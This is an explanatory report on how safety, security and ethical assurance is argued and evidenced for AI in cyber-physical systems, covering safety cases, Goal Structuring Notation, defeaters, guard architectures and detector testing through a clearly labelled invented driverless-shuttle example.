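# Assurance of AI in cyber-physical systems: how safety, ethical and security concerns are evaluated and communicated to the public

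## What assurance means when AI controls a physical system

In a cyber-physical system, computers sense and act on the physical world. Examples include aircraft flight controls, surgical robots, nuclear plant shutdown systems and driverless cars. According to *cyber physical systems*, an entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the computing and physical parts together determine how the whole system behaves. A software error can therefore cause a collision, and a worn brake can make correct software dangerous. Assurance means producing justified confidence that such a system has a stated property, usually that it is acceptably safe or secure. Engineers have long done this for aircraft and reactors, but it has become harder now that machine learning, which derives a program's behaviour from data instead of written rules, helps to steer vehicles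 among people who did not choose to be near them.

The current international vocabulary, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim is or will be true. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of the system, with limits on the conditions under which it applies, how long it applies, and how much uncertainty remains. "This bus is safe" is too vague to be a claim, but "On this route, on a dry road, this bus stops before reaching a pedestrian in at least 999 crossings out of 1,000, until the next software update" qualifies because it could be shown to be false.

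A test checks one function against a pass/fail criterion, according to *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a plain-language guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). Assurance uses test results as evidence, but it also includes the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and for very dangerous systems confidence has to rest mostly on that reasoning. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) show why in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, using figures from aviation. A catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operating life of all airliners of a type. Those airliners make between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the failure rate must stay at or below roughly one in a billion hours. But if a system has run for *n* hours without failing and nothing else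 is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running another *n* hours without failure. Showing the airliner rate by testing alone would therefore take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years, and more than a century even with a thousand copies running side by side. Airliners can fly because engineers have other grounds for confidence, chiefly a close understanding of the design, so testing has to settle only a much smaller remaining doubt.

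In certification, an authority declares that a system meets stated requirements. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that in aviation the authority approves one particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness rules. A certificate's value depends on the assurance work behind it, increasingly so for road vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task under set conditions. Three months earlier, according to the session record at GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative had told the forum that the drafts relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (the structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably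 safe) and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. In FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international motoring federation, said that the rules were the start of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

Reassurance changes how people feel about a system, and it can do so without evidence. Assurance, by contrast, includes a deliberate search for negative evidence, and Dstl warns that a team that has found none has probably not looked hard enough. An operator that publishes only its successes is reassuring the public, even if every figure is true.

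### Acceptably safe, for a stated use

From here on, this report uses an invented example, and all the figures in the example are invented too. A transport operator runs ten driverless shuttles on an urban route in daylight and at dusk. The shuttles travel at no more than 30 km/h and must stop for pedestrians.

A hazard is a condition of the system that could lead to harm, such as a shuttle moving towards a pedestrian it has not detected. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), the guide that writers of safety standards follow, that probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard (how many cross the route), how often the hazardous event happens (a missed detection), and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm (the pedestrian jumps back).

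The same guide sets an order for reducing risk. Designers first change the design itself, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on information for users, because guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. The shuttle's speed limit belongs to the first step, since a vehicle at 30 km/h carries 36% of the kinetic energy it would carry at 50 km/h, whatever its software does. Emergency braking belongs to the second step, and painted warnings on the street belong to the third. Each measure can bring new hazards, such as hard braking that throws a standing passenger to the floor, so designers then repeat the analysis. The risk that remains at the end is called residual risk, and it is never zero.

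In assurance, "safe" always means acceptably safe. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of their society. They also note that the public tends to take "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, and they advise writers to avoid the adjective where they can, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

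How much risk is tolerable is a value judgment that can't be derived from the machine itself. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, as saying that Germany has roughly 3,200 traffic deaths a year and that even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. On that view, a tenfold improvement on human drivers would not be enough. The UN forum's January 2026 draft, as quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, instead requires the system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. Both positions concern only cars. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, does not assume that the same level of residual risk is acceptable across machines and uses. This seems right, because a factory can train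 its workers and fence off a robot arm, but a city can't take similar precautions with its pedestrians.

The stated use matters as much as the level of risk. Engineers call the conditions in which a system is designed to work (places, speeds, weather, light) its operational design domain. The shuttles' domain is their one route, at speeds up to 30 km/h, in daylight or dusk. A perfect record in those conditions is no evidence that they are safe at night. The idea comes from driverless vehicles, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* proposes extending it to AI in general, arguing that nobody can assess the safety of a general-purpose model without limits on its possible uses.

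Even a mathematical proof depends on such conditions. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of research on guarantees for cyber-physical systems, distinguishes a guarantee about a model of the system from a guarantee about the real one. The first carries over to the second only when the assumptions that link them hold. For example, at 30 km/h the shuttle covers 8.3 metres a second. If the software needs half a second to react and the brakes then slow the shuttle by 5 metres per second every second, it travels 4.2 metres before braking and *v*²/2*a* = 6.9 metres during it, for a total of about 11 metres. On ice, the brakes might slow it by only 2 metres per second every second, and the total would be more than 21 metres. The dry-road calculation is still correct, but it doesn't describe the icy road, so the claim that rests on it is false unless the operational design domain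 excludes ice.

### Accident, attack and unfair harm

Safety, in the narrow sense, concerns accidental harm. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an example from San Francisco in which a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw the victim under a driverless car run by the company Cruise, which then dragged the victim several yards. Cruise lost its licence to operate in the city, probably in part because of its poor first response to the incident.

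Security is about harm caused by an attacker. *AI Security Assurance* (Shukla, Wen and Katt, 2025) gives the example of a stop sign subtly altered so that an image-recognition model mistakes it for a yield sign. The vehicle may have no faults and an excellent safety record before the attack. That record is a poor guide to the risk of attack, because an attacker looks for the rare input that causes a failure and then repeats it on purpose.

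Ethical concerns include harm that falls unfairly on some people and harm for which nobody is held responsible. Suppose the shuttles fail to detect 0.1% of pedestrians on foot and 1% of pedestrians in wheelchairs, and that wheelchair users make up 2% of those who cross. The overall miss rate is about 0.12%, close to the rate for people on foot, so it hides the tenfold higher rate for wheelchair users. On accountability, Dstl observes that a person who willingly misuses a machine can be held responsible for the result, but that responsibility is much harder to trace when a human merely oversees an AI-based system that causes harm the overseer did not intend.

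ISO/IEC warn designers in general terms that a measure against one risk can create another that is intolerable. Suppose the operator wants a remote stop, so that a control room employee who sees danger on camera can halt any shuttle by radio. This lowers the risk of accidents, but an intruder who gets into the radio link could halt all ten shuttles at once, perhaps in the path of an ambulance. Engineers can make the shuttles reject every command whose sender they cannot verify. That blocks the intruder, but it could also block an employee whose credentials have expired when a child runs into the road. The employee also needs live video of the street, so passersby who do not use the service lose some privacy. No formula determines how to balance safety, security and privacy in this case, so somebody has to decide, and the people who bear the consequences have reason to ask who decided and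 why.

### Why learned components are hard to assure

Classical safety engineering aims at what Bloomfield and Rushby call near-complete understanding. Engineers identify the hazards, write requirements that eliminate or reduce them, derive a specification for each part, and build the parts. Then they check that the specification fulfils the requirements, that the program fulfils the specification, and that any code which no requirement called for does no harm. (A software library is the usual case of such code: the engineers need one function and install hundreds.)

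A pedestrian detector that learns from images does not fit the first step of this procedure, because nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in every posture, coat and light. Engineers supply examples instead. Dstl describes training data as a partial expression of the requirements, in the sense that pictures of cats show the system what should count as a cat. If the shuttle's training images include few people carrying umbrellas at dusk, the requirements have a gap that no reviewer will find by reading a document. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. According to the paper, this gap widens when the environment is unpredictable and when decisions pass from a person, who understands the context, to a machine that does not.

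A neural network may contain millions or billions of numerical weights, which training has adjusted in small steps. An engineer can inspect every weight and still be unable to explain why the detector missed a particular cyclist. The check that surplus code is harmless fails too, because nobody can identify the weights that cause unwanted behaviour. Dstl notes that an attacker who changes only a small amount of training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears in very specific circumstances, which makes it hard to spot.

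Behaviour also depends on the data, so past evidence may not hold when the data change. The detector may work well on the images it learned from but badly on images that differ from them. New street furniture, dark winter coats or a replacement camera can cause this difference, which is known as distribution shift. Rueß and Burton (2022) add in *Safe AI* that a network can get even some of its training examples wrong and that small changes in an input may alter the output unpredictably. For this reason, Dstl recommends new tests after every change to the data, the algorithm or the computing hardware.

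ISO 26262, the main standard for electronics in road vehicles, deals with components that break or contain design faults, and engineers trace how each fault spreads through the system. But a learned detector can miss a child when nothing has broken. A later standard on "safety of the intended functionality", ISO 21448, covers such cases. Engineers search for conditions that expose a weakness, such as low sun shining into a camera, deal with the ones they find, and argue that those they have not found are rare enough. Burton and McDermid object that the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for "rare enough", and that in complex systems some unknown conditions will always remain.

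Rueß and Burton's example of emergency braking shows where the difficulty lies. Let *S* be the set of situations that engineers know to be safe, and let *EB* be the braking manoeuvre. The safety requirement is then *EB*(*S*) ⊆ *S*, meaning that braking that begins in a safe situation never leads out of the safe set. Engineers can hope to prove this for the mechanics of braking. But the software works from an internal model of the street, a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds, which a learned detector supplies. If the child is missing from the list, the shuttle does not brake, even though the proof is still valid.

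One response is to trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that engineers can assure by classical methods and that intervene when something goes wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby favour this approach but concede that it is limited, because the simpler components guarding a self-driving car must themselves recognise other road users, which they can hardly do without machine learning. The alternative is to gather evidence about the learned component directly, and Bloomfield and Rushby describe the two approaches as ends of a spectrum.

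Human drivers are opaque too, but authorities can license them after a short test because long experience has shown how people in general see, react and err. This gives some support for accepting an opaque detector, but that experience doesn't carry over to the detector. Human drivers also err differently from one another, whereas all ten shuttles run the same detector, so any flaw in it is present in every shuttle on every trip.

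### Trust, trustworthiness and the people concerned

Trustworthiness means the qualities that would justify trust in a system. Trust is what people feel, and surveys can measure it, but they don't show whether the system is trustworthy. Either can exist without the other. A pedestrian who has watched a hundred shuttles stop may step out in front of the next one at night, outside the conditions it was built for. A passenger may refuse a vehicle that is better than the taxi she takes instead. Dstl warns that without sufficient assurance, people may use a system while it is still unsafe or wait too long and lose its benefits.

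Assurance has several audiences with different needs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes safety assurance as a process of developing, communicating and challenging evidence. Engineers can do all three, and they need the full argument with its weak points marked because they have to repair those weak points. Regulators need enough of the argument to grant, refuse or withdraw permission. In Burton and McDermid's account, they also represent society's expectations about the acceptable level of residual risk. Passengers need to know where and when the service runs, what it cannot do, and whom to call.

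Bystanders are an easy audience to overlook. Shukla and colleagues mention users, operators and regulators as stakeholders whose expectations security assurance should consider. The ISO/IEC guide also covers bystanders, since its first step in reducing risk is to identify the likely users, including vulnerable ones, and the other people the product affects. A pedestrian on the shuttle route hasn't bought a ticket or read any instructions. She can avoid the risk only by staying off the street, and she depends on a regulator to question the operator on her behalf.

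## How a safety case is argued

Some safety rules prescribe what an operator must do, such as which valve to fit. Others set a goal and leave the operator to argue that it has been met. A safety case is that argument, written down with its evidence. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers in fields from health care to high-rise building have since adopted them. Developers of automated vehicles now write them too. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes a framework from Aurora, a US self-driving company, that starts from the claim that the driving system is acceptably safe and divides it into a tree of smaller claims about the whole development process.

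Work on the safety case should start when development starts and continue until the operator retires the system. An engineer who writes the case the week before launch can only defend decisions already made.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

The argument in a safety case connects evidence, such as a brake test report, to a claim, such as "The shuttle stops within 12 metres once the brakes engage." If the test used one empty shuttle on a dry morning, the argument must include reasons why the result supports a claim about ten shuttles full of passengers. These reasons are easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues found them missing from a proposed safety case for general-purpose AI, which placed evidence directly under the claim that the system posed no risk of novel cyberattack.

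Few important claims connect to evidence in one step. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote a set of argument templates for Dstl, list five moves that lead from a vague claim to one that evidence can support. Engineers can make the claim more precise, divide it into parts, replace it with an equivalent claim about something else, calculate or prove it, or attach evidence to it directly. Each move needs a side claim that justifies it. Suppose an engineer divides "the shuttle does not hit pedestrians" into a claim about the brakes and a claim about the detector. The side claim, that only the brakes and the detector matter, is false because the software that decides when to brake matters too.

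Safety cases can run to hundreds of pages, so engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. Researchers at the University of York developed the most widely used notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in the 1990s. In GSN, a rectangle represents a claim, called a goal. A parallelogram represents a strategy, which explains how the goals below it support the goal above. A circle, called a solution, points to a piece of evidence. Other shapes record context, assumptions and justifications. A small diamond under a goal marks it as unfinished, so readers can see at a glance where the argument stops.

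### A fragment for the shuttles

The operator of the ten invented shuttles wants to claim that they pose an acceptable risk to pedestrians on their route, in daylight or at dusk. That is too vague to test, so the operator and its regulator agree on a limit of one pedestrian hit every ten years, on average, across all ten shuttles. The operator then divides the claim by the ways in which a shuttle could hit someone. The shuttle might detect the person too late, or detect the person and fail to brake. The brakes might be weak, or the person might step out so close that no vehicle could stop.

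The distance at which detecting a pedestrian becomes too late can be calculated from physics, without knowing how the detector works. The operator limits normal braking to 3 metres per second every second, gentler than in the earlier stopping calculation, so that standing passengers stay on their feet. At 30 km/h the shuttle still travels 4.2 metres in the half second between detection and braking, but braking now takes 11.6 metres, about 16 metres in all. The software also waits for five camera images, half a second's worth, before it accepts that it has seen a person, which adds 4.2 metres. With half a metre more for error in the person's estimated position, the detector has to start recognising a pedestrian about 21 metres ahead.

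The same arithmetic shows a hazard that a better detector can't remove. If someone steps out from behind a van 10 metres ahead, the shuttle takes a second to recognise the person and start braking, and it is still moving at 28 km/h when it reaches them. Emergency braking at 5 m/s² would reduce this only to 26 km/h. To stop in time with normal braking, the shuttle could be travelling at no more than 19 km/h, so the operator needs a separate claim that it slows down wherever parked vehicles hide the kerb.

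How often may the detector fail? Suppose that the shuttles find a pedestrian in their path 200 times a day, or 73,000 times a year, and that one serious miss in ten ends in a collision because most people get out of the way. One collision in ten years then allows one serious miss a year, or 1 in 73,000 encounters, even if the operator spends its whole allowance on this hazard. The fragment now looks like this in GSN, written as text:

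- Goal: the shuttles hit a pedestrian no more than once in ten years. Context: the one route, up to 30 km/h, daylight or dusk, no ice.
  - Strategy: argue over each way in which a shuttle could hit a pedestrian. Justification: the hazard analysis found no others.
    - Goal: the shuttle detects pedestrians in its path in time to stop.
      - Strategy: derive the distance from the braking physics. Assumption: the brakes always deliver 3 metres per second every second.
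        - Goal: the detector seriously misses no more than 1 in 73,000 pedestrians who are in view from 21 metres.
          - Solution: test results, still to come.
    - Goal: the shuttle brakes for every pedestrian it detects. Unfinished.
    - Goal: the brakes perform as assumed. Unfinished.
    - Goal: the shuttle slows where people could step out at close range. Unfinished.

Salay and colleagues argue that published safety cases for automated driving usually lack the middle of this chain. They cite a template whose sample top claim is at most 89 crashes per million miles and which claims, far below that, that an object detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of images, with nothing connecting the two figures. They propose looking for patterns of errors that cause a crash in a particular driving situation. Missing a pedestrian in one image at 50 metres is harmless, but missing one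 in most images at 20 metres is dangerous. Engineers then bound how often the situation arises, how often the error pattern occurs in it, and how often the two together end in a crash. The shuttle calculation is a crude version of this, and it gives the detector's developers a target tied to the risk of a crash.

### Evidence for a learned detector

The solution at the bottom of the fragment is still empty. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to fill it for a machine-learned component in six stages. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument, and developers may have to return to another stage if the result is bad.

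In the first stage, scoping, engineers decide which safety requirement the detector must meet, given the rest of the system and its surroundings. If a radar also looks for obstacles, the detector's requirement may be less demanding. As evidence, engineers record the requirement, here recognition from 21 metres, and the system and street on which it depends. Engineers using AMLAS assume that the requirement is correct, because it comes from the safety analysis of the whole vehicle, so the method will not reveal an error in the operator's braking figure.

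Next, the developers translate the requirement into terms that suit the detector, which draws boxes around people in images. In one of the guidance's examples, each box must be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. For a shuttle that judges distance from the height of the box, a box 10% too tall errs on the safe side, because someone 21 metres away seems to be 19 metres away. A box that is too small makes the person seem farther away than they are, so the operator would also have to limit how small a box can be. Other requirements cover robustness, for instance that the detector works across the expected range of light and for people in any posture. To check the requirements, experts review them, or engineers simulate a system that exactly meets them and observe whether it behaves safely. The simulation is valuable evidence because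 it can show that the shuttle might fail to stop even if the detector passes every test.

Data management produces evidence that the images represent street conditions. The developers check the images for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Strict completeness soon becomes impossible. The guidance gives the example of a road-sign reader with 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. The developers can instead list the gaps and explain why they are tolerable. The data can also be unbalanced. In the data behind a DeepMind model for predicting kidney failure, 93.6% of the patients were men, and a shuttle dataset could similarly underrepresent wheelchair users. A separate team collects verification data intended to make the model fail and hides it from the people who train the model.

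In the learning stage, developers train several candidate models, test them on data held back from training, and choose one. The log of their choices and the results of these internal tests become evidence. One such choice is the detector's threshold. A lower threshold detects more pedestrians but makes the shuttle brake for shadows, which endangers standing passengers.

Verification produces the most direct evidence about the subclaim, because people independent of the developers run the tests on the hidden data. Hawkins and colleagues describe a network that predicts stopping distance and operates safely everywhere in its tested range except at three points, where the testers would have to gather more data. Mathematical proof can also contribute, but a proof that the network's answer stays the same when every pixel changes by less than 0.06 gives little evidence of how the network performs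 in rain.

In deployment, the chosen model runs on the shuttle's own computer, so engineers can measure the delay they had assumed to be half a second. If the computer takes 0.9 seconds under load, the stopping distance grows from 16 metres to 19. The evidence consists of integration tests in set scenarios and a log of the errors engineers expect and how the rest of the shuttle handles them. The tests may include a trial in which the detector runs on the route without controlling anything.

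AMLAS covers only the learned component, and mainly models that learn once from labelled examples. Researchers have paid less attention to how the vehicle operates among the people working around it. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, reviewed 22 demonstration projects from a York programme on assuring autonomy, in fields from farming to shipping. Only one, on AI for the Welsh ambulance service, used a method for studying the whole working environment, with observations and interviews about the staff, their tasks and their organisation. A shuttle operator that followed the other 21 might understand its detector well but not know what its control room staff do when two shuttles need help at once.

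The key standard for a whole driverless vehicle is UL 4600, a US standard for evaluating autonomous products, first published in 2020. Bloomfield and colleagues count it among the standards that set objectives without prescribing exactly how a developer must show it has met them. UL 4600 requires a structured safety case and lists topics the case must cover, but it sets no minimum stopping performance or number of test miles. The shuttle operator would therefore have to justify the 21 metres rather than simply pass a standard braking test, and an assessor could reject its reasoning even if every test result was good.

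### Raising doubts on purpose

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of the case. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds, following informal logic. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a recording of a shuttle driving past a pedestrian it should have stopped for. An undercutting defeater removes the reason for believing a claim without showing that it is false.

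Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 1 image out of 100. The shuttle takes a majority vote over five images, so it overlooks someone only if the detector fails in at least three of them. If the failures are independent, the probability is 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² plus two tiny terms, or about 1 in 100,000, which is better than the 1 in 73,000 that the safety case requires. A reviewer points out that the five images show the same person in the same coat against the same hedge, so whatever hides her in the first image probably hides her in the rest. This objection is an undercutting defeater. It invalidates the calculation by undermining the assumption of independence, but it does not show that the shuttle puts pedestrians at risk.

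To answer the defeater, the operator counts whole approaches instead of images. Recordings from the route show a serious miss in 1 of every 2,000 approaches, nearly always at dusk, which would mean 37 misses and three or four collisions a year. The operator adds an infrared camera, retrains the detector and measures again on new recordings. The rate falls tenfold to 1 in 20,000, or about one collision every three years, but this still does not meet the claim. Defeaters are most useful when, as here, they lead to changes in the vehicle as well as the document.

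Bloomfield and Rushby build this practice into an approach they call Assurance 2.0. They hold that a strong case should be indefeasible, meaning that no remaining doubt could overturn it. They also hold that it should rest on established theories and that critics should examine it by arguing against it. Salay and colleagues adopt Rushby's related proposal to make every step inside the argument deductive, so that if the lower claims are true, the upper one must be true. Uncertain inference then occurs only at the bottom, in the step from evidence to the lowest claims. The shuttle operator's mistake was to multiply without stating the uncertain assumption of independence. Under Rushby's rule, it would have had to state that assumption as a claim and find evidence for it.

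### Guards, or confidence in the AI

The operator still has to reduce collisions from one every three years to one every ten. It could improve the detector until the evidence for it is good enough, or surround it with simpler components called guards. Bloomfield and Rushby call the first approach the trustworthiness perspective and the second the dependability perspective.

Guards work very well for some machines. A drone can fly under the control of any AI if a conventional navigation system checks that it stays inside a permitted volume of air and a conventional guidance system takes over when it strays. The safety argument then hardly involves the AI. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that designers change the machine's task, where they can, to make such a guard possible. Their example is a shuttle bus, which no longer needs sophisticated perception if it runs on a dedicated track.

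On a shared street, the guard has to know where people are, so the two strategies overlap. If the guard takes its list of nearby objects from the main detector, it inherits whatever that detector misses. If it uses its own learned detector, it needs the same kind of evidence as the component it guards. Two detectors that each fail once in 10,000 encounters will both fail in the same encounter more often than once in 100 million, because a scene that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, still recommend guards and diverse components, but advise engineers to estimate how often failures coincide, using experimental data where possible.

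A guard without machine learning, such as a radar that triggers the emergency brake, can be assured by classical methods, but it can't tell a cardboard box from a child and brakes hard for both. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which emergency brakes on ordinary cars were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at intersections.

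Bloomfield and Rushby prefer an arrangement borrowed from nuclear power, where a limitation system steps in before the plant needs its shutdown system. In a vehicle, the main AI drives, a second AI with different perception corrects it, and a simple brake is the last resort. The safety claim rests on the brake. The second AI only has to keep the brake's interventions rare enough for passengers to tolerate, and modest evidence can support that claim. Bloomfield and Rushby also propose several simple guards, each suited to a narrow set of conditions, with an assured selector to switch between them.

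Suppose the shuttle operator fits a radar brake, and track tests show that it cuts the share of serious misses that end in a collision from one in ten to one in fifty. Then 73,000 encounters × 1/20,000 × 1/50 gives 0.07 collisions a year, or one in about 14 years, and the case passes with a small margin for the other hazards. A good reviewer would then raise another defeater, that the pedestrians the cameras miss are not a random sample. If most of them are half hidden by parked vans, the radar may do worse than it did on the track.

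### Criticisms and replies

The most notorious failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*, gave the physical cause as leaking fuel ignited by an exposed hot pipe. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser, Haddon-Cave (2009) reported in *The Nimrod Review*. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the extracts in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, and it missed the key dangers.

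The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's conclusions that the work had become a tick-box exercise and that competent writers would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. He partly blamed the notation. A GSN diagram starts with its conclusion at the top, which encourages the writer to look only for support, and consultants had produced charts several yards long that were too unwieldy to reason with. A shuttle operator whose first year passed without incident would be similarly tempted to assume its service was safe.

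Haddon-Cave proposed that the ministry rename safety cases "risk cases". *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), a presentation by the UK Military Aviation Authority, the regulator created after his review, reports that the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected that one. A new name would probably have changed little by itself. Using defeaters addresses confirmation bias more directly, because someone has the job of finding fault. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a counter case, which sets out to refute the claim. Both methods depend on who carries them out. The Nimrod's safety case missed the fire hazard even though QinetiQ was its independent adviser.

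Feakins and colleagues argue that the charge of "paper safety" applies to safety cases done badly. In a proper one, they say, engineers record how they identified and reduced risks from the start, and keep the record up to date while the system is in service, for instance by tying measured indicators to its claims. They make the same reply to Greenblatt, a critic of safety cases for advanced general-purpose AI, who thinks that the format distorts developers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Haddon-Cave did not give up on the method either. In *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), he told the nuclear industry that building a safety case can be tedious or rewarding, depending on attitude. Feakins and colleagues have a fair point, but a method that protects people only when its users have the right attitude needs an outside check on that attitude.

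Keeping the case current is harder when the AI changes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that classical cases assume a system's behaviour stays the same after engineers validate it. An AI application may depend on a model that its supplier updates without notice. If that happened to the shuttles' detector, the figure of 1 in 20,000 would apply to software the shuttles no longer run. The paper proposes reusable templates and tools that update the case with each new test, but its worked example is a government system for evaluating tenders, which can't physically injure anyone.

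It would also be valuable to put a number on how confident the reader should be. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if an engineer is already 95% confident, from the way a system was built, that it has no serious faults, then after *n* hours without failure the engineer can expect about 10*n* more. Testing alone would justify far fewer. A fleet that needs 100,000 safe hours in its first year would then need 10,000 hours of testing without failure, and the first year's record would support the second year's operation. This reasoning depends on the 95% confidence, which comes from understanding the design, so it may not apply to a system with learned components.

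Confidence in individual claims is also hard to combine into confidence in the whole case. If a case rests on five independent claims, each with 95% confidence, the whole has 77%. With 50 claims it has 8%, so a team that examined its system more thoroughly and wrote down more claims would seem to have a worse case. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the calculation of confidence as a research topic, and say that in many situations engineers will deal with the defeaters until they judge that none is significant. That approach is honest, but outsiders have to trust the engineers' judgment because they have no figure to check.

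Researchers have done little to measure whether safety cases reduce harm. Feakins and colleagues reconstruct the usual argument for using them in advanced AI, which is that safety-critical industries use safety cases and have useful techniques, so AI developers should use safety cases too. Long use is some evidence that they work, but nuclear plants and aircraft also gained better designs and stricter inspection over the same decades, and nobody ran the same industry without safety cases for comparison. Haddon-Cave's view that a competent safety case would have saved the Nimrod is an expert's judgment about a single aircraft. An easier experiment would plant known errors, such as the false independence of the five images, in copies of one safety case and count how many each group of reviewers finds. This would measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, but not whether safety cases reduce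 pedestrian injuries.

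## What tests, simulation and proof show before release

The shuttle operator's safety case depends on a few numbers, such as one serious miss in 20,000 approaches, that engineers must produce before the service opens. They test the detector on recorded images that were not used to develop it, stage dangerous situations on a track, drive the shuttle through streets in simulation, and prove mathematical statements about the software. The results support claims about the real route only as far as the test conditions resemble it.

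### Measuring the detector

Developers usually summarise a detector by its average accuracy on images held back from training, but this is the wrong measure for the shuttle because it counts harmless and dangerous misses alike. Two detectors that each miss 100 of 10,000 pedestrian images both score 99%, but one that misses people 15 metres away at dusk is far more dangerous than one that misses people 60 metres away.

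The operator's count of whole approaches corrects for this, since a serious miss is an approach in which the shuttle hasn't accepted a detection of the person by about 16 metres away. Testers should also record the distance at which the shuttle accepted each detection, because it shows the safety margin even when there is no miss. The margin is wide if acceptance in daylight always comes at 30 metres or more, but narrow if it often comes at 18 metres at dusk, even if no serious miss has happened yet.

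The operator then sorts the approaches by light, clothing and obstruction. Suppose its figure of 1 in 20,000 came from these recordings:

| Condition | Approaches | Serious misses |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight, in full view | 45,000 | 0 |
| Dusk, in full view, light clothing | 8,000 | 0 |
| Dusk, in full view, dark clothing | 5,000 | 1 |
| Partly hidden, any light | 2,000 | 2 |

The miss rate for partly hidden people is 1 in 1,000, twenty times the average. The average also changes with the season. If dusk approaches to people in dark clothing rise from 5,000 to 20,000 in winter, replacing daylight ones, the same detector would have about six misses in 60,000 approaches. Even with the radar brake, that means a collision about every seven years, more often than the agreed limit of one every ten years. All these estimates are very uncertain because they rest on only three misses, a count consistent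 with a long-run average of anything from under one to nearly nine.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) builds this weighting into a general method. The method divides the possible inputs into small regions and estimates how often the model errs in each, including on slightly altered inputs. It then weights each region by how often the system will encounter it in use, a distribution engineers call the operational profile. The result estimates the chance of an error on a random input from real operation. This estimate is accurate only if the profile is, and the profile may rest on guesses. The shuttle operator, for example, may have to guess in July how many people will wear dark coats in December.

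### Staged scenarios and a regulator's driving test

Hard cases are rare in ordinary traffic, so testers stage them with dummies on a closed track. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for consumers, tests automatic braking this way. Its *AEB VRU Test Protocol* (2019) has annexes on the dimensions of the obstruction and on testing in low light.

To choose scenarios, engineers start with a description such as "a person steps out from behind a parked van." They list the quantities that can vary, take plausible ranges from recordings or accident reports, and pick values to run. Ten stepping-out distances, five walking speeds, three light levels, three kinds of clothing and four degrees of obstruction make 1,800 combinations, or 150 hours of track time at five minutes each. Covering every pair of values takes little more than 50 runs but may miss a failure that needs three conditions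 at once. Either way, "100% coverage" refers only to what is on the list, so testers can reach it without testing scooters if nobody listed them.

UN Regulation No. 157 (R157) shows how a regulator uses scenarios. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes for long periods without the driver. It has been in force since January 2021, according to the UN treaty record. The amended text, *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), applies at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. Manufacturers have to pass track and public road tests and explain their safety approach to the testing body, particularly for conditions that the tests leave out.

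*The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) lists six areas of track tests: keeping the lane, an object blocking the lane, following another vehicle, a vehicle cutting in, a vehicle cutting out, and the sensors' field of view. Some requirements are exact. The original text, as reproduced by Lexploria, requires a car at 60 km/h to stay at least 26.7 metres, or 1.6 seconds, behind the one in front.

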